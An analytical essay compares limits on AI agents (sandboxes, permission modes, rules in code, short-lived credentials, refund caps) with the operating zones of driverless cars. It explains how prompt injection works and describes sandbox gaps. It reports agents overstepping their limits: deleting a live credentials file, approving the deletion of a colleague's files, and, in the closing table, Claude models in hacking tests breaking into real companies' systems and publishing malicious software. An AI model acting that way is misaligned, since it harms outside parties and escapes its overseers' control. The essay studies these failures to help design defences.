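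The company made the comparison itself, and the result depends on these adjustments. But modest errors in the adjustments could not account for an 82% difference, and with this many miles driven, luck is unlikely to explain the difference in injury crashes as a whole.

But a crash rate is a poor measure of how well the cars handle their limits. A car that drives through a work crew's cones without hitting anyone, or blocks an intersection for half an hour, doesn't add to the count of injury crashes. The freeway closure incidents that led to California's ban might not have changed the 82% figure at all.

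An average can also hide where the remaining crashes occur. If human drivers would have had 100 injury crashes over some distance, 82% fewer leaves 18. The 82% figure would be the same whether those 18 were spread evenly over ordinary streets or all happened at roadworks. Most of the 270 million miles were probably on ordinary streets, since public freeway rides began only in November 2025 and Waymo suspended them for part of the spring. The figure therefore contains little information about freeways and even less about freeways with closed lanes.

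The people at risk differ too. Passengers and other road users benefit when a fleet has fewer crashes, but a construction worker behind the cones relies on cars staying out of the closed lane, however well they drive on city streets.

California's DMV took account of this difference in its order, which barred driverless freeway operation but let Waymo continue on surface streets, where the company has most of its experience. Some passengers will presumably make their freeway trips with human drivers instead, who may crash more often. Waymo's city figures can't show whether any added risk from those trips outweighs the danger to road crews. The regulator would need to know how often the cars meet a closed lane and how often they drive into it.

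## What would a permitted area for an AI agent consist of?

Waymo and its regulators could draw a car's limits on a map. An agent that issues refunds has no position on a map, so its permitted area has to consist of lists of the tools it may use, the data it may read, the people and accounts it may send things to, and the amounts and times allowed. Most of these limits exist in ordinary software, and each has a rough equivalent in a garage like P6.

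| In the garage | Nearest counterpart for an agent | Where the counterpart is weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Operation zone | Sandbox, plus lists of tools, data and recipients | Different programs enforce different lists, which can leave gaps |
| Speed limit | Caps on amounts and on actions per minute | Each tool needs its own cap |
| Lighting, radio link and similar conditions | Checks that data is current and connected systems work | Largely missing from current products |
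| Sensors in the building | Logs of the agent's requests and their results | Logs rarely show what happens afterwards in other people's systems |
| Check of the route and other requirements before the car moves | Policy check outside the model | Covers only rules that somebody can write as code |
| Driving permission, which expires within about a second | Short-lived credentials | Often last for minutes or hours |
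| Stop button | Revocation of credentials | Takes time to reach every system and doesn't undo completed actions |

The third row covers faults like the outdated order database that led the shop's agent to refund a kettle twice. The products below have many settings for what an agent can access, few for how fast it may act, and hardly any for how good its information must be before it acts.

### Sandboxes for coding agents

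Coding agents write and run programs, and their makers document the limits placed on them in detail. Two of the main coding agents are OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes between Codex's sandbox mode, which determines what it can technically do, such as where it can write files and whether it can reach the network, and its approval policy, which determines when it must ask first. On a developer's own computer, Codex by default has no network access and can write only in its working folder and in temporary folders. Even in those folders, the version history and Codex's own settings are read-only. If a developer turns on network access, Codex can reach any domain unless the developer also turns on a filter that admits only listed domains.

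Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Anthropic describes it as a boundary that the operating system enforces around shell commands, the typed instructions that start programs. A command in the sandbox can write to the project folder and a temporary folder. By default, it can also read almost everything on the computer, including files that contain credentials. It can't connect to the internet directly. A program outside the sandbox checks the name of each site the command tries to contact against a list of permitted sites, which starts empty.

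The limits an operating system sets on a running program are the closest thing an agent has to a garage wall. The operating system applies them itself, so they hold even if the model chose a bad command or the command does more than its name suggests.

However, the sandbox restricts only part of what the agent does. Claude's tools for editing files and fetching web pages run outside it and follow separate permission rules, so the web tool may still reach a site that shell commands can't. Developers can also exempt a command from the sandbox. If the exempt command runs a script in the project folder, Claude can rewrite the script and then run it with the developer's full access. To close these gaps, a company can run all of Claude Code in a container or a virtual machine.

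A list of allowed sites is also a cruder limit than a wall. If a developer allows github.com, where millions of people store code, the agent can reach the company's own project there but may also be able to send data to a stranger's. Anthropic warns of this risk and says sandboxing is "not a complete isolation boundary".

If the sandbox can't start, for instance because software is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. A garage with the same default would let cars drive after its sensors had failed. An administrator can change the setting so that Claude Code won't start without the sandbox.

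It also matters who controls the settings. OpenAI (2026) describes how its administrators set limits on Codex that its engineers can't override. The network policy lets Codex reach expected sites, blocks others, such as the text-sharing site pastebin.com, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Drivers at P6 likewise can't widen the operation zone to save time. A developer working alone with a coding agent, however, can usually widen its limits whenever they get in the way.

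### Permission modes

A permission mode determines which actions the agent may take without asking. Anthropic's Claude Code has six. In Manual mode, a person approves most actions that change files, run commands or use the network. Another mode lets Claude freely edit files in the project folder, and plan mode lets it investigate but not change the source code. The dontAsk mode blocks any action that would otherwise need a person's approval, which suits unattended jobs. The bypassPermissions mode skips nearly all checks, although explicit bans still apply.

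The sixth, auto mode, is now the standard starting mode for interactive sessions. A second model, the classifier, reviews most actions that fixed rules don't settle, except routine ones such as edits in the project folder. By default it blocks mass deletion of cloud storage, changes to live systems and many other actions. The classifier doesn't receive the contents of files and web pages that Claude has read, so hostile text in them can't reach it directly.

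If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action. OpenAI's optional reviewer for Codex likewise blocks an action if its review fails or times out. In this respect, the agents resemble the car at P6, which needs a current permission to move. By default, however, a missing sandbox does not stop an action in Claude Code.

Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push", which means Claude shouldn't upload its changes. The classifier enforces such a limit by rereading the conversation before each decision. When a conversation gets long, Claude Code condenses it, and the message with the limit may disappear. Anthropic therefore recommends a written deny rule for any limit that must always apply.

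Permissions can last longer than this. When a command in the sandbox asks to contact a new site, the user can choose "Yes, and don't ask again", and Claude Code saves that permission for future sessions. A permitted area that starts small can therefore grow with each new request unless somebody removes old permissions.

### Permissions that lapse

Some of the newer features in coding agents work partly like the garage's permission to drive, which lapses unless renewed.

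In auto mode with the sandbox on, Claude includes in a command a list of the sites that the command needs. The classifier reviews the command and the list together. If it approves, Claude Code opens those sites for that command only and closes them when the command ends. The access has no separate time limit, so a command that runs all night keeps it until the command ends.

The cloud version of Codex works in two phases. During setup, it can use the network and any secrets the developer has provided to install what the project needs. The system removes the secrets before the agent starts, so the agent can't misuse them. The agent then works offline unless the developer allows network access.

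Claude Code can also hide a credential from the commands that use it. Each command receives only a placeholder, and the program that controls network access inserts the real credential when a request goes to an approved site. If a malicious script sends the placeholder somewhere else, the recipient can't use it. The feature depends on an experimental setting for inspecting encrypted traffic, and developers have to list the credentials they want to protect.

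None of these is quite like a driving permission. A closer match would be a credential that lasts, say, 30 seconds, which a separate system renews only while its own checks pass. The agent would then lose access if the checks failed or the system running them broke down. However, one fault in that system would stop every agent that depends on it, possibly in the middle of a job.

### Browser agents

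A browser agent clicks and types on websites, often while its user is logged in to email, bank and shopping accounts. The main danger is prompt injection, in which text on a web page, such as a product review, contains instructions that the agent then follows.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google limits the agent in its browser. For each task, the agent may read one set of sites, and may read, click and type on a second set. To shop for a recipe, for example, it might read the ingredients on a food blog and fill a basket at a supermarket. Information from the blog could reach the supermarket, but the agent would have no access to the user's bank. A separate component decides which sites are relevant to the task, and it doesn't see web content, so a malicious page can't make it add another site.

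Google's first version tracked only the sites where the agent could act. Google said it would tune the system after seeing how it affected people's tasks. Unlike a garage's boundary, which is the same for every car, the agent's boundary has to change with each request, and a model has to set it.

Chrome also has a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal and can veto the action if it doesn't. It receives only a description of the action, such as adding a T-shirt to a basket, so it has less information than the main model, but web pages can't manipulate it directly.

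Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists actions that Claude may not take in the browser in any mode, including making purchases, creating accounts and permanently deleting files or messages. Chrome's own agent, by contrast, may go as far as the payment page and then try to get the user's permission or hand over the last step. Companies can also restrict Claude to approved sites. If an employee opens a blocked site, the page loads, but Anthropic disables Claude's tools on it.

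Claude also isn't allowed to follow instructions it finds in emails or web pages. Simple code can check a site against a list, but it can't determine whether an agent clicked a button to do what the user wanted or to follow an instruction on a web page. That part of the boundary presumably depends on models' judgement.

### Checks outside the model

A company can put a rule in the agent's instructions, have a second model look for violations, or write the rule as code that every request must pass. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) compares rules in code with rules in the agent's instructions. One business rule it gives as an example is that refunds above $50 require approval. Code can check this by comparing the requested amount with 50, and a cleverly worded complaint doesn't affect the comparison.

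The tests covered agents that handle airline bookings, medical records and other specialised work. In one test, replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5 cut the share of runs that broke a rule from 52% to 20%. This is a large improvement, but a business could hardly accept a violation in one of every five conversations. An airline agent in the same test could cancel a flight that the customer had already taken, because only its instructions prohibited this.

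Hong and colleagues found that code could enforce 74% of the rules in three such tests, and that 95% of those needed only simple checks, mostly of the details in a tool request. The agents completed at least as many tasks as before. One possible reason is that an agent learns why its request was refused and can try something else.

The 74% figure is probably too high for agents in general. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 tests of agent safety and security, and 85% of them had no rules precise enough to verify. The tests with such rules were all for agents with a narrow job and a fixed set of tools. A permitted area is therefore likely to be easier to define for the shop's refund agent than for a general assistant with access to someone's whole computer, just as P6 was easier to prepare than a city.

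An agent can have different permitted areas for different tasks. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, survey agents that run computer networks and IT systems. They propose an "operational assurance contract", which specifies, for each level of autonomy, the tools for reading and for making changes, and the checks the agent can't bypass. It also sets a budget for the work, a way to reverse changes, and the records to keep. An agent might diagnose a fault and draft a repair by itself, but have no tool for applying the repair.

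Bilal and colleagues found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, and much less for agents that change systems, where mistakes are more serious. A company that follows their scheme would widen an agent's permitted area only as the evidence improved.

### An ODD for language-model agents

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) apply the operational design domain directly to language-model agents in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. Their position paper argues for a design and reports no experiments.

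They start with W, the set of all states of the world that the agent could encounter in use. The ODD is a subset of W that somebody has certified. Each state has five dimensions:

- the physical layout, including obstacles
- what the sensors can detect
- the context, such as the time of day and how many people are present
- governance, meaning who has authorised what and where
- social conditions, such as privacy.

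The first three come from existing standards for cars, and Bensalem and colleagues added the last two. An institution may forbid a robot to drive through a crowded corridor at a certain hour, even if the robot is able to do so.

The system can only estimate the state of the world from its sensors. It outputs a yes or no on whether the estimated state is inside the ODD, and the same estimate always produces the same output, so that auditors can reproduce it. The output can still be wrong if the estimate is wrong, as when Waymo's software failed to recognise a construction zone.

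Inside the ODD, the agent also has an "autonomy envelope" with three parts: a level of autonomy, a set of permitted actions and tools, and the longest time it may run before a checkpoint. The system reports its state as nominal, degraded or in need of a minimal risk condition. In a degraded state, the agent can continue with fewer tools or less autonomy. This would let the shop's agent keep answering questions about orders while the payment system was unreliable.

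Their example is a robot in an elderly-care facility. A caregiver asks it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone's rest. The robot's plan has to pass three layers of checks:

- The user layer compares the plan with the request, the rules and ethical limits before the robot looks at its surroundings. It would reject a plan that left out the water, or one that took the robot through a bathroom with its cameras on.
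- The operational layer checks the current state of the building. Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, so the layer blocks that visit. The corridor to Room 12 is dim but still within the ODD, provided the robot keeps below a certain speed.
- The functional layer controls the movement itself. It holds the robot when a resident steps into the corridor and limits the force of its arm. In Room 18 someone has moved the furniture, so it reports the obstacle to the layers above, which can change the plan.

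If two layers set different limits, the stricter one applies.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check could do all this, because the information arrives at different times. Suppose the robot has the same plan on two days, but Room 15 is free on only one of them. A check of the plan alone would give the same result on both days. Even with the same plan and the same building, one trip may end in a collision while another doesn't, and nobody can know which until the robot moves. Checking the plan afterwards would be too late, because physical actions generally can't be undone. They conclude that any design with fewer than three separately certified stages either leaves something uncertified or rebuilds the three stages inside one component.

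The last clause makes the claim hard to refute. A single program that made all the checks in the right order would count as three layers with hidden boundaries, so almost any design that worked would confirm the theory. A more modest version is still useful, which is that some checks have to wait for information and that auditors can examine checks more easily if they are separate.

The proposal also estimates how often the robot stays safe by multiplying the layers' success rates. With illustrative rates of 95% for the user layer, 94% for the operational layer when the user layer has succeeded, and 96% for the functional layer when both have, the robot stays safe in about 86% of runs (0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96). Roughly one run in seven would break a safety requirement, which is far too many for a care home.

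The numbers also contain errors. One formula, which the paper presents as a lower bound on safety, is an upper bound. It gives 83.0%, while the paper calculates the exact value as 82.6%. A second formula, also supposedly exact, gives the 86% above because its assumptions contradict those behind the 82.6%. The case for layers doesn't depend on these figures, but they aren't a reliable estimate of how safe such a robot would be. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a good method for estimating the real rates, and that a new model would require new estimates.

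### Does the argument hold for purely digital work?

The argument relies on actions that cannot be undone, conditions the agent discovers only by looking, and movement that continues between decisions. Digital work has these features to varying degrees.

A payment or an email is about as hard to undo as anything a robot does. But if a coding agent edits a file in a project with version history, a developer can restore the old version. Checking that kind of work afterward can be enough, as long as the check happens before the changes reach customers.

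The order of the checks also differs between the robot and a refund agent. The robot's user layer approves the plan before the robot looks at the building, but a refund agent can't plan much before it looks up the order, because the shop's policy depends on the price and the delivery date. The agent alternates between reading and acting, so it needs a check of its intentions and a check of its circumstances before each important action, and the two checks often use the same information.

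The case for a separate functional layer is weakest. A robot's arm keeps moving after the system approves the movement, whereas a refund is one request with an exact amount and recipient. Code can inspect the whole request and the total paid so far before any money moves. The shop could combine the operational and functional checks without losing anything, provided the payment system checks and pays in a single step. Otherwise another program might refund the same kettle between the check and the payment.

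Coding agents are more like the robot, because a command can start a program that runs for hours, and the command's text may not reveal what the program will do. Claude Code therefore checks the command before it starts and has the operating system limit the program while it runs, which is similar to the division between the operational and functional layers. Three layers make sense for agents that start long processes, but some digital agents may not need them.

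### The refund agent's stopping distance

Suppose the shop, now working in dollars, gives its agent three tools with these limits:

- `look_up_order` shows only the orders of the customer in the conversation.
- `issue_refund` pays only to the card used for the order, with at most $50 per refund and one refund every two seconds.
- `send_email` writes only to the address on the order.

The shop's systems enforce these limits, so the model can't change them. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* also advises developers to use separate environments for users who must not share data, so the shop runs each conversation in its own environment. The two-second limit applies to all conversations together.

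One morning the payment system's confirmations stop reaching the agent. It assumes that a $50 refund has failed and keeps resending it. An employee notices and revokes the agent's credential, but the payment system checks for revoked credentials only once a minute. In the worst case, the agent continues for another 60 seconds and sends 30 more refunds, totaling $1,500.

The sum is the cap per refund, multiplied by the delay and divided by the time between refunds. Changing any of the three settings changes the loss in proportion:

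| Cap per refund | Time between refunds | Revocation delay | Most the agent could pay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 2 seconds | 60 seconds | $1,500 |
| $25 | 2 seconds | 60 seconds | $750 |
| $50 | 10 seconds | 60 seconds | $300 |
| $50 | 2 seconds | 10 seconds | $250 |
| $25 | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | $25 |

A car's stopping distance works in a similar way. If the brakes take one second to respond, the car travels almost 3 metres in that time at 10 km/h and more than 8 metres at 30 km/h. The refund rate corresponds to the car's speed, and the revocation delay corresponds to the time before the brakes respond. Braking then adds a distance that grows with the square of the speed. The agent has no equivalent of this braking distance, because it can't make another refund once the payment system rejects its credential.

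The $1,500 covers only the time after the employee acts. If it took ten minutes to notice the problem, the agent would already have made 300 refunds worth $15,000. Faster revocation doesn't reduce that earlier loss, but a lower cap or a slower rate reduces the losses both before and after the employee acts.

A short-lived credential can also help with both. If it lasts 30 seconds and its renewal depends on a check for repeated refunds, the agent loses access within 30 seconds of a failed check, without anyone watching, and can pay out at most $750 in that time. If the credential renews automatically without a check, its short life adds no protection until somebody stops the renewals. With an hour-long credential that the shop can't revoke, the agent could pay out $90,000.

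The shop also has to decide whether to limit refunds per conversation or across all conversations. If each conversation had its own two-second limit, ten conversations with the same fault could pay out $15,000 in one minute. A daily budget of $500 for all refunds would stop the loss after ten payments, however long the revocation took, but honest customers would have to wait once the budget ran out.

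One refund every two seconds is probably much faster than the shop needs. If the shop makes 200 refunds a day, the average gap is about seven minutes. A limit of one per minute would cause a short queue at busy times and cut the worst-case loss after revocation from $1,500 to $50.

The best limit for this particular fault would be for the payment system to refuse any refund that takes the total refunded on an order above what the customer paid. If the agent had already refunded a $50 order in full, its second attempt would fail. The rule would also stop the agent from getting round the cap by splitting one large refund into several small ones, if they came to more than the customer had paid. The shop would still need the cap and the rate limit in case many customers learned to invent convincing complaints, since each of those refunds would be within the price of its order.

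## Why are the limits of a digital task harder to define?

The shop could write down limits for its refund agent because every refund goes back to the card used for an order, and the order has a price. Many of the tasks people give to agents have no such record, so a sensible list of tools, recipients and amounts can still permit the wrong action or block the right one.

### Effects that leave the permitted area

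A car in a garage can damage only what it reaches, so confining the car to an area also confines any damage to that area. An agent can send an email without leaving its permitted area, but the recipient is outside it and may forward the message, act on it or rely on it in a dispute.

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper on policies for agents, mentions a browsing agent that got a "not found" result during a search, then collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails. A general assistant may well need permission to search, read pages and send email, so a list of permitted tools would not have stopped the agent.

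Even a chatbot that can only answer questions has effects outside the conversation. Hong and colleagues cite the case of Air Canada, which had to pay a customer its chatbot had misled. A company that caps the number of messages an agent sends still can't limit what people do after reading them.

### One action with two purposes

An agent asked to refund the person who sent the user money last week has to make a payment, but the same payment would be theft if the user had only asked for a summary of their inbox. Tiffany and colleagues use this example to show that a fixed rule fails for a general assistant, because it must either allow payments, which leaves the inbox task open to theft, or forbid them, which makes the refund impossible.

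Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) point out in *Contextual Agent Security* that deleting an email may be right or wrong depending on its content, whether the account is for work or personal use, and whether the user wants to erase sensitive messages or clear out junk. The system at P6, by contrast, doesn't need information about why a driver has come to the airport.

People also leave much of their purpose unstated. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, casually asked four coding agents to tidy up a folder. The folder contained some obvious junk and an old-looking file with the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Three of the agents deleted that file. In a separate comparison, Claude Code never overstepped when the request stated what it was allowed to do, but it overstepped in 17.1% of runs when the researchers removed that statement.

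The models that review an agent's actions have the same problem. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2026) examines the reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files connected to a range of tickets. The test's answer key allowed the agent to delete only that user's own files, but the user hadn't mentioned this limit. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved.

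Of the 143 actions that went too far in these tests, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. The researchers then added one sentence to each request, such as one that let the agent delete only a certain user's files in a certain project. Wrong approvals fell from 67–92%, depending on the product, to 8–26%. The reviewers also blocked fewer legitimate actions.

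Using a stronger reviewer without that sentence didn't help Codex or Qwen Code. It seemed to help Claude Code, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict in the second stage of review, and the product treats a refusal as a block.

These results are more encouraging about the models than about users, because the added sentences came from the answer key and so contained exactly the right rules. A real user would have to realise beforehand that the colleague's files were at risk.

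### Permitted tools that combine

Suppose an assistant is allowed to read customer records and edit the company's public website. Each permission is reasonable alone, but together they let the assistant publish the records. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes sequences of authorised requests that add up to more access than any single policy was meant to give.

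*When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) examined 1,520 add-ons for agents, called skills, from the ClawHub registry. It tested 211,575 pairs in which each skill seemed safe by itself, and a scanner flagged 22% of them for matching at least one of ten forbidden patterns. After a human audit of a sample, the researchers estimated that about 18% of the flagged matches were real risks. That still leaves thousands of dangerous combinations that a review of one skill at a time would have missed.

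The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of tools. The shop's refund agent has three tools, which make three pairs, so a person can consider each one. An assistant with 600 tools has about 180,000 pairs, not counting sequences of three or more.

### Text that contains instructions

Agents are open to prompt injection because they receive both their task and their information as text. Cars at P6 take their instructions from the garage system, so nobody can redirect them by writing on a wall.

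Tsai and Bagdasarian set up a test inbox containing an email that asked for all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to be forwarded to a certain address. Forwarding them was appropriate if the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails, but not if the user had only asked it to sort the inbox. An agent without restrictions forwarded them even when it had only been asked to sort.

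Banning agents from following any outside instruction would be simple, but it would stop a lot of ordinary work. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a checkout page with the text "Please log in first". An agent has to follow that instruction to buy anything, whereas the same words in a customer review would be suspicious. When the researchers tested filters that look for malicious instructions, two had so much trouble telling helpful from harmful text that agents using them completed almost no tasks.

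### Needs that appear during the work

Tiffany and colleagues consider a user who asks an agent to do the tasks on an online to-do list. Nobody can know which tools the agent will need until it has read the list. A policy written beforehand must either allow almost everything after that point or make the job impossible.

The Sapien system first permits only fetching the task list. A model then writes limits for the tasks on it. This is much tighter than permitting everything, but anyone who can edit the list can influence the limits.

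Coding has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents under a policy that allowed connections to 205 internet domains, a list adapted from Claude Code's defaults. The official solutions to 36 of the 89 test tasks needed a total of 30 outside domains, only nine of which were on the list. But agents could usually get the same software from a permitted site, and the network limit alone made only one task impossible.

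The access an agent needs also changes during a task, so a limit that is right at the start may be too tight partway through and too loose by the end. *Lingering Authority* (2026) concerns coding agents that keep access they needed for an earlier step.

### What rules in code can and can't cover

The study by Hong and colleagues gives the best estimate of how much of a permitted area fixed rules can define. Of the 80 safety and security tests they reviewed, 49 included no safety requirements for the agent. Another 19 included only general goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe", without defining "unsafe".

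They then examined three sets of precise rules. Code could enforce 42 of 51 rules for an airline agent, 17 of 18 for a voice assistant in a car, and 34 of 57 for an assistant that handles medical records. Together these give the 74% mentioned earlier, but the share ranges from 60% to 94%, so the average depends heavily on which jobs were chosen. The medical rules are also less realistic than the others, because a language model wrote them for the study.

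Without the code, agents broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% to 78% of runs, even though their instructions contained the rules. The rate was highest when simulated users tried to make the medical assistant misbehave. With the code, violations necessarily fell to zero, because the code rejected exactly the requests that the researchers counted as violations. That count excludes violations of rules that code can't enforce.

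Those remaining rules concern things like tone, inventing facts, following steps in order, and common sense. For instance, the airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. A company could enforce this in code by blocking compensation until the customer types the word "compensation", but the code would also block it for a customer who writes "I want my money back".

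Hong and colleagues use the term "domain-specific" for agents that have a narrow job and a fixed set of tools. General-purpose agents, such as Claude Code, take on open-ended tasks with broad tools.

Only five of the 25 tests for domain-specific agents had precise rules that applied across tasks, so even for a narrow job, someone has to write the rules.

### Can a learned system have an ODD?

In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper for the 2024 safety conference SAFECOMP, Ryan and McDermid doubt that even a carefully written domain fits a learned system.

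They accept that the idea works for conventional machines. Engineers can build a machine for a certain range of temperatures, and a simple sensor can detect when it gets too hot. The operator also understands the surroundings much as the designers did. But a learned system works with arrays of numbers, and the situations it handles badly may not match any category people would think of.

Their example is an image recogniser that classified a piece of street art as a bus. An operational design domain (ODD) can exclude fog, darkness or steep roads, but the people writing it would hardly think to exclude that piece of art. They also cite a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, in which an automated test car kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. They think a more detailed ODD or more training data would fill some of these gaps but might give people false confidence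 about the rest. They would rather have engineers probe the learned system to find out where it actually works, though they are unsure how feasible that is.

Ryan and McDermid wrote mainly about machines that perceive physical surroundings, but their argument seems at least as strong for language-model agents. Sensors can measure the lighting in a garage, but no instrument measures whether a request is ambiguous or a complaint is sincere. In the design by Bensalem and colleagues, all later guarantees lapse once the agent is outside its ODD, so those guarantees depend on an estimate of whether the agent is still inside it, and that estimate may itself come from a learned system.

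Khlaaf (2023) had proposed ODDs for AI in general in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, arguing that a model with no defined use has so many possible applications that nobody can assess its risks. Both positions can be right. Defining the use gives evaluators a manageable set of situations to test, but it doesn't show that the model will behave well in all of them.

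### Limiting actions instead of describing the world

A company can avoid part of this problem by limiting what the agent can do instead of trying to describe every condition in which it will perform well. The idea is much older than AI agents. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) quotes a 1975 paper by the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder, who wanted access to be based on "permission rather than exclusion", with no access as the default.

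Code that refuses refunds above $50 works whether or not the model has understood the complaint. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that an agent can't misuse credentials it never receives, however capable it is. Ryan and McDermid's objection is weak against such limits, because the limits don't depend on how the model represents the world.

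However, these limits restrict the damage without making the agent's choices correct. An agent with a $50 cap can still refund the wrong people. Somebody also has to decide which actions to permit, and that depends on the purpose of the task. The paper on task-based permissions proposes computing permissions from the text of each task, but the text is often too vague. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a test that required rewriting some tasks first, for example because a request mentioned "necessary channels" without naming them.

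As a compromise, Sapien has a model write a policy for the task before the agent starts. The model sees only the user's request and the tools' documentation, and code enforces the policy. For the refund to last week's sender, the policy can require the agent to fetch the list of transactions first and then make a payment only if the recipient and amount are on that list. The policy doesn't need to describe anything beyond the bank's own records.

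Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that there is generally no policy that permits only appropriate actions. For instance, code can't determine whether an email faithfully summarizes a document, so Sapien has another model make that narrow judgment. If that model is fooled, the limits on the recipient and the number of emails still apply.

*SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether agents respect different people's access rights, supports the same division of work. Its results favour using code to refuse requests when a program can check that they aren't allowed, and using model training to reduce failures on legitimate requests.

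### How much usefulness do limits cost?

Agents are valuable because they are flexible, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that this tempts developers to give them broad access from the start. Some agents do use more access than a task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which six of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

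Tighter limits can make agents less useful, but the cost varies a lot:

| Test | Limit | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsai and Bagdasarian, file and email tasks | Ban on all changes | 14 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Same tasks | Policy written for each task | 14 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Hong and colleagues, airline agent with GPT-5 | Rules in code | 68% | 70% |
| Hong and colleagues, voice assistant in a car | Rules in code | 59% | 72% |
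| Tiffany and colleagues, long office and software tasks | Policy written for each task | 45 of 80 | 43 of 80 |
| Davidovich and colleagues, 82 coding tasks | One strict policy for all tasks | 72.5% | 65.1% |

The tasks and models differ, so the rows aren't directly comparable, and the small change for the airline agent could be chance. Still, limits that fit the job reduced performance only slightly in these tests, and sometimes improved it. Using a single strict policy for every task reduced performance more.

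Some earlier results were too optimistic about defences against malicious instructions. Many defences seemed to reduce agents' performance very little on AgentDojo, a widely used test, but Li and colleagues found that only six of its 97 tasks required the agent to change its plan along the way. They built 60 tasks that all required such changes, and defences that relied on the initial plan lost much of their usefulness.

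Sapien's tests show that protection can also be weaker when limits are hard to define. Its policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo's short tasks, but only 62–85% on the longer tasks in the table, even though agents completed nearly as many of the longer tasks as they did without the policies. The attacks on the longer tasks were harder to block because they used tools that the tasks themselves needed. These figures are for a severe case, in which an attacker already controls the agent completely.

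Davidovich and colleagues tested 12 coding agents under restrictions on the network, the file system and administrator rights, like those in many companies. On the full set of 89 tasks, the agents' success rates fell by 7 to 18 percentage points and their costs rose by 16% to 167%. Seven of the tasks had no solution that the policy allowed, so the table covers only the other 82.

Most of the losses came from tasks whose official solution broke the policy. Success fell from 70% to 55% on those 32 tasks and barely changed on the other 50. A company could therefore try known solutions under a new policy to find out which work will suffer before it uses an agent.

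The agents rarely gave up when the policy blocked them. In two tasks the researchers examined closely, the extra cost came almost entirely from workarounds, such as building software from its source code. The agents learned about the limits only from error messages. Sapien shows the agent its policy and explains each refusal, which may be one reason its limits add less cost.

### Which tasks can people bound well?

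Reid and colleagues recommend a tightly restricted agent for straightforward work that needs a bit more flexibility than ordinary software offers, such as answering product questions, processing claims or handling refund disputes. People can write most of the rules for these jobs in advance, and code can check them against the company's records. These restrictions make the agent much less versatile, but that hardly matters if the company only wants it to process claims.

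Sandboxes and version history limit the damage a coding agent can do, but the sites and software it needs vary from task to task.

An agent that summarises an inbox is relatively easy to limit. It doesn't need to send messages, make payments or delete anything, so its owner can withhold the tools for doing so. The emails are still unpredictable and may contain hostile instructions, so a bad email could distort the summary.

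Limits are much harder to define for requests to tidy up old files, do everything on a list or sort out a trip. The right action depends on facts the user hasn't mentioned or the agent learns only later, and the agent needs powerful tools to do the job.

Users can make some of these requests safer by being specific. When requests in the tests by Yang and colleagues named the exact thing to change, the three coding agents proposed an action that went too far in at most 3% of cases. This rose to between 31% and 75% when the requests gave only a range of tickets and didn't limit the work to the user's own items. But if users have to find and name every file they want an agent to delete, they do most of the tidying themselves.

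## What happened when AI agents acted outside their permitted area?

In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their agents had entered computer systems without permission. Anthropic published one of the most detailed accounts, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, in September. It covers four cases, all from tests of how well the company's Claude models could hack.

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to retrieve a piece of secret information, the flag. The models were meant to stay inside a sealed test environment, and Anthropic told them in every prompt that they had no internet access. But they did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. The prompts also didn't list which systems belonged to the exercise.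 As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic includes in its released products.

| Model | How it came to leave the exercise | What it did outside | What ended the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | Accidentally made its own target unreachable | Took control of an outside organisation's machine and read one person's personal information | It used up its computing allowance |
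| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Failed to find the flag, then found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | Downloaded user records and changed some of them | The company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Decided that publishing a software package would get it into the target | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security firm's database | The session timed out |
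| Internal research model | Lost its target, which shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into another company's system and downloaded files | It recognised a real company and stopped |

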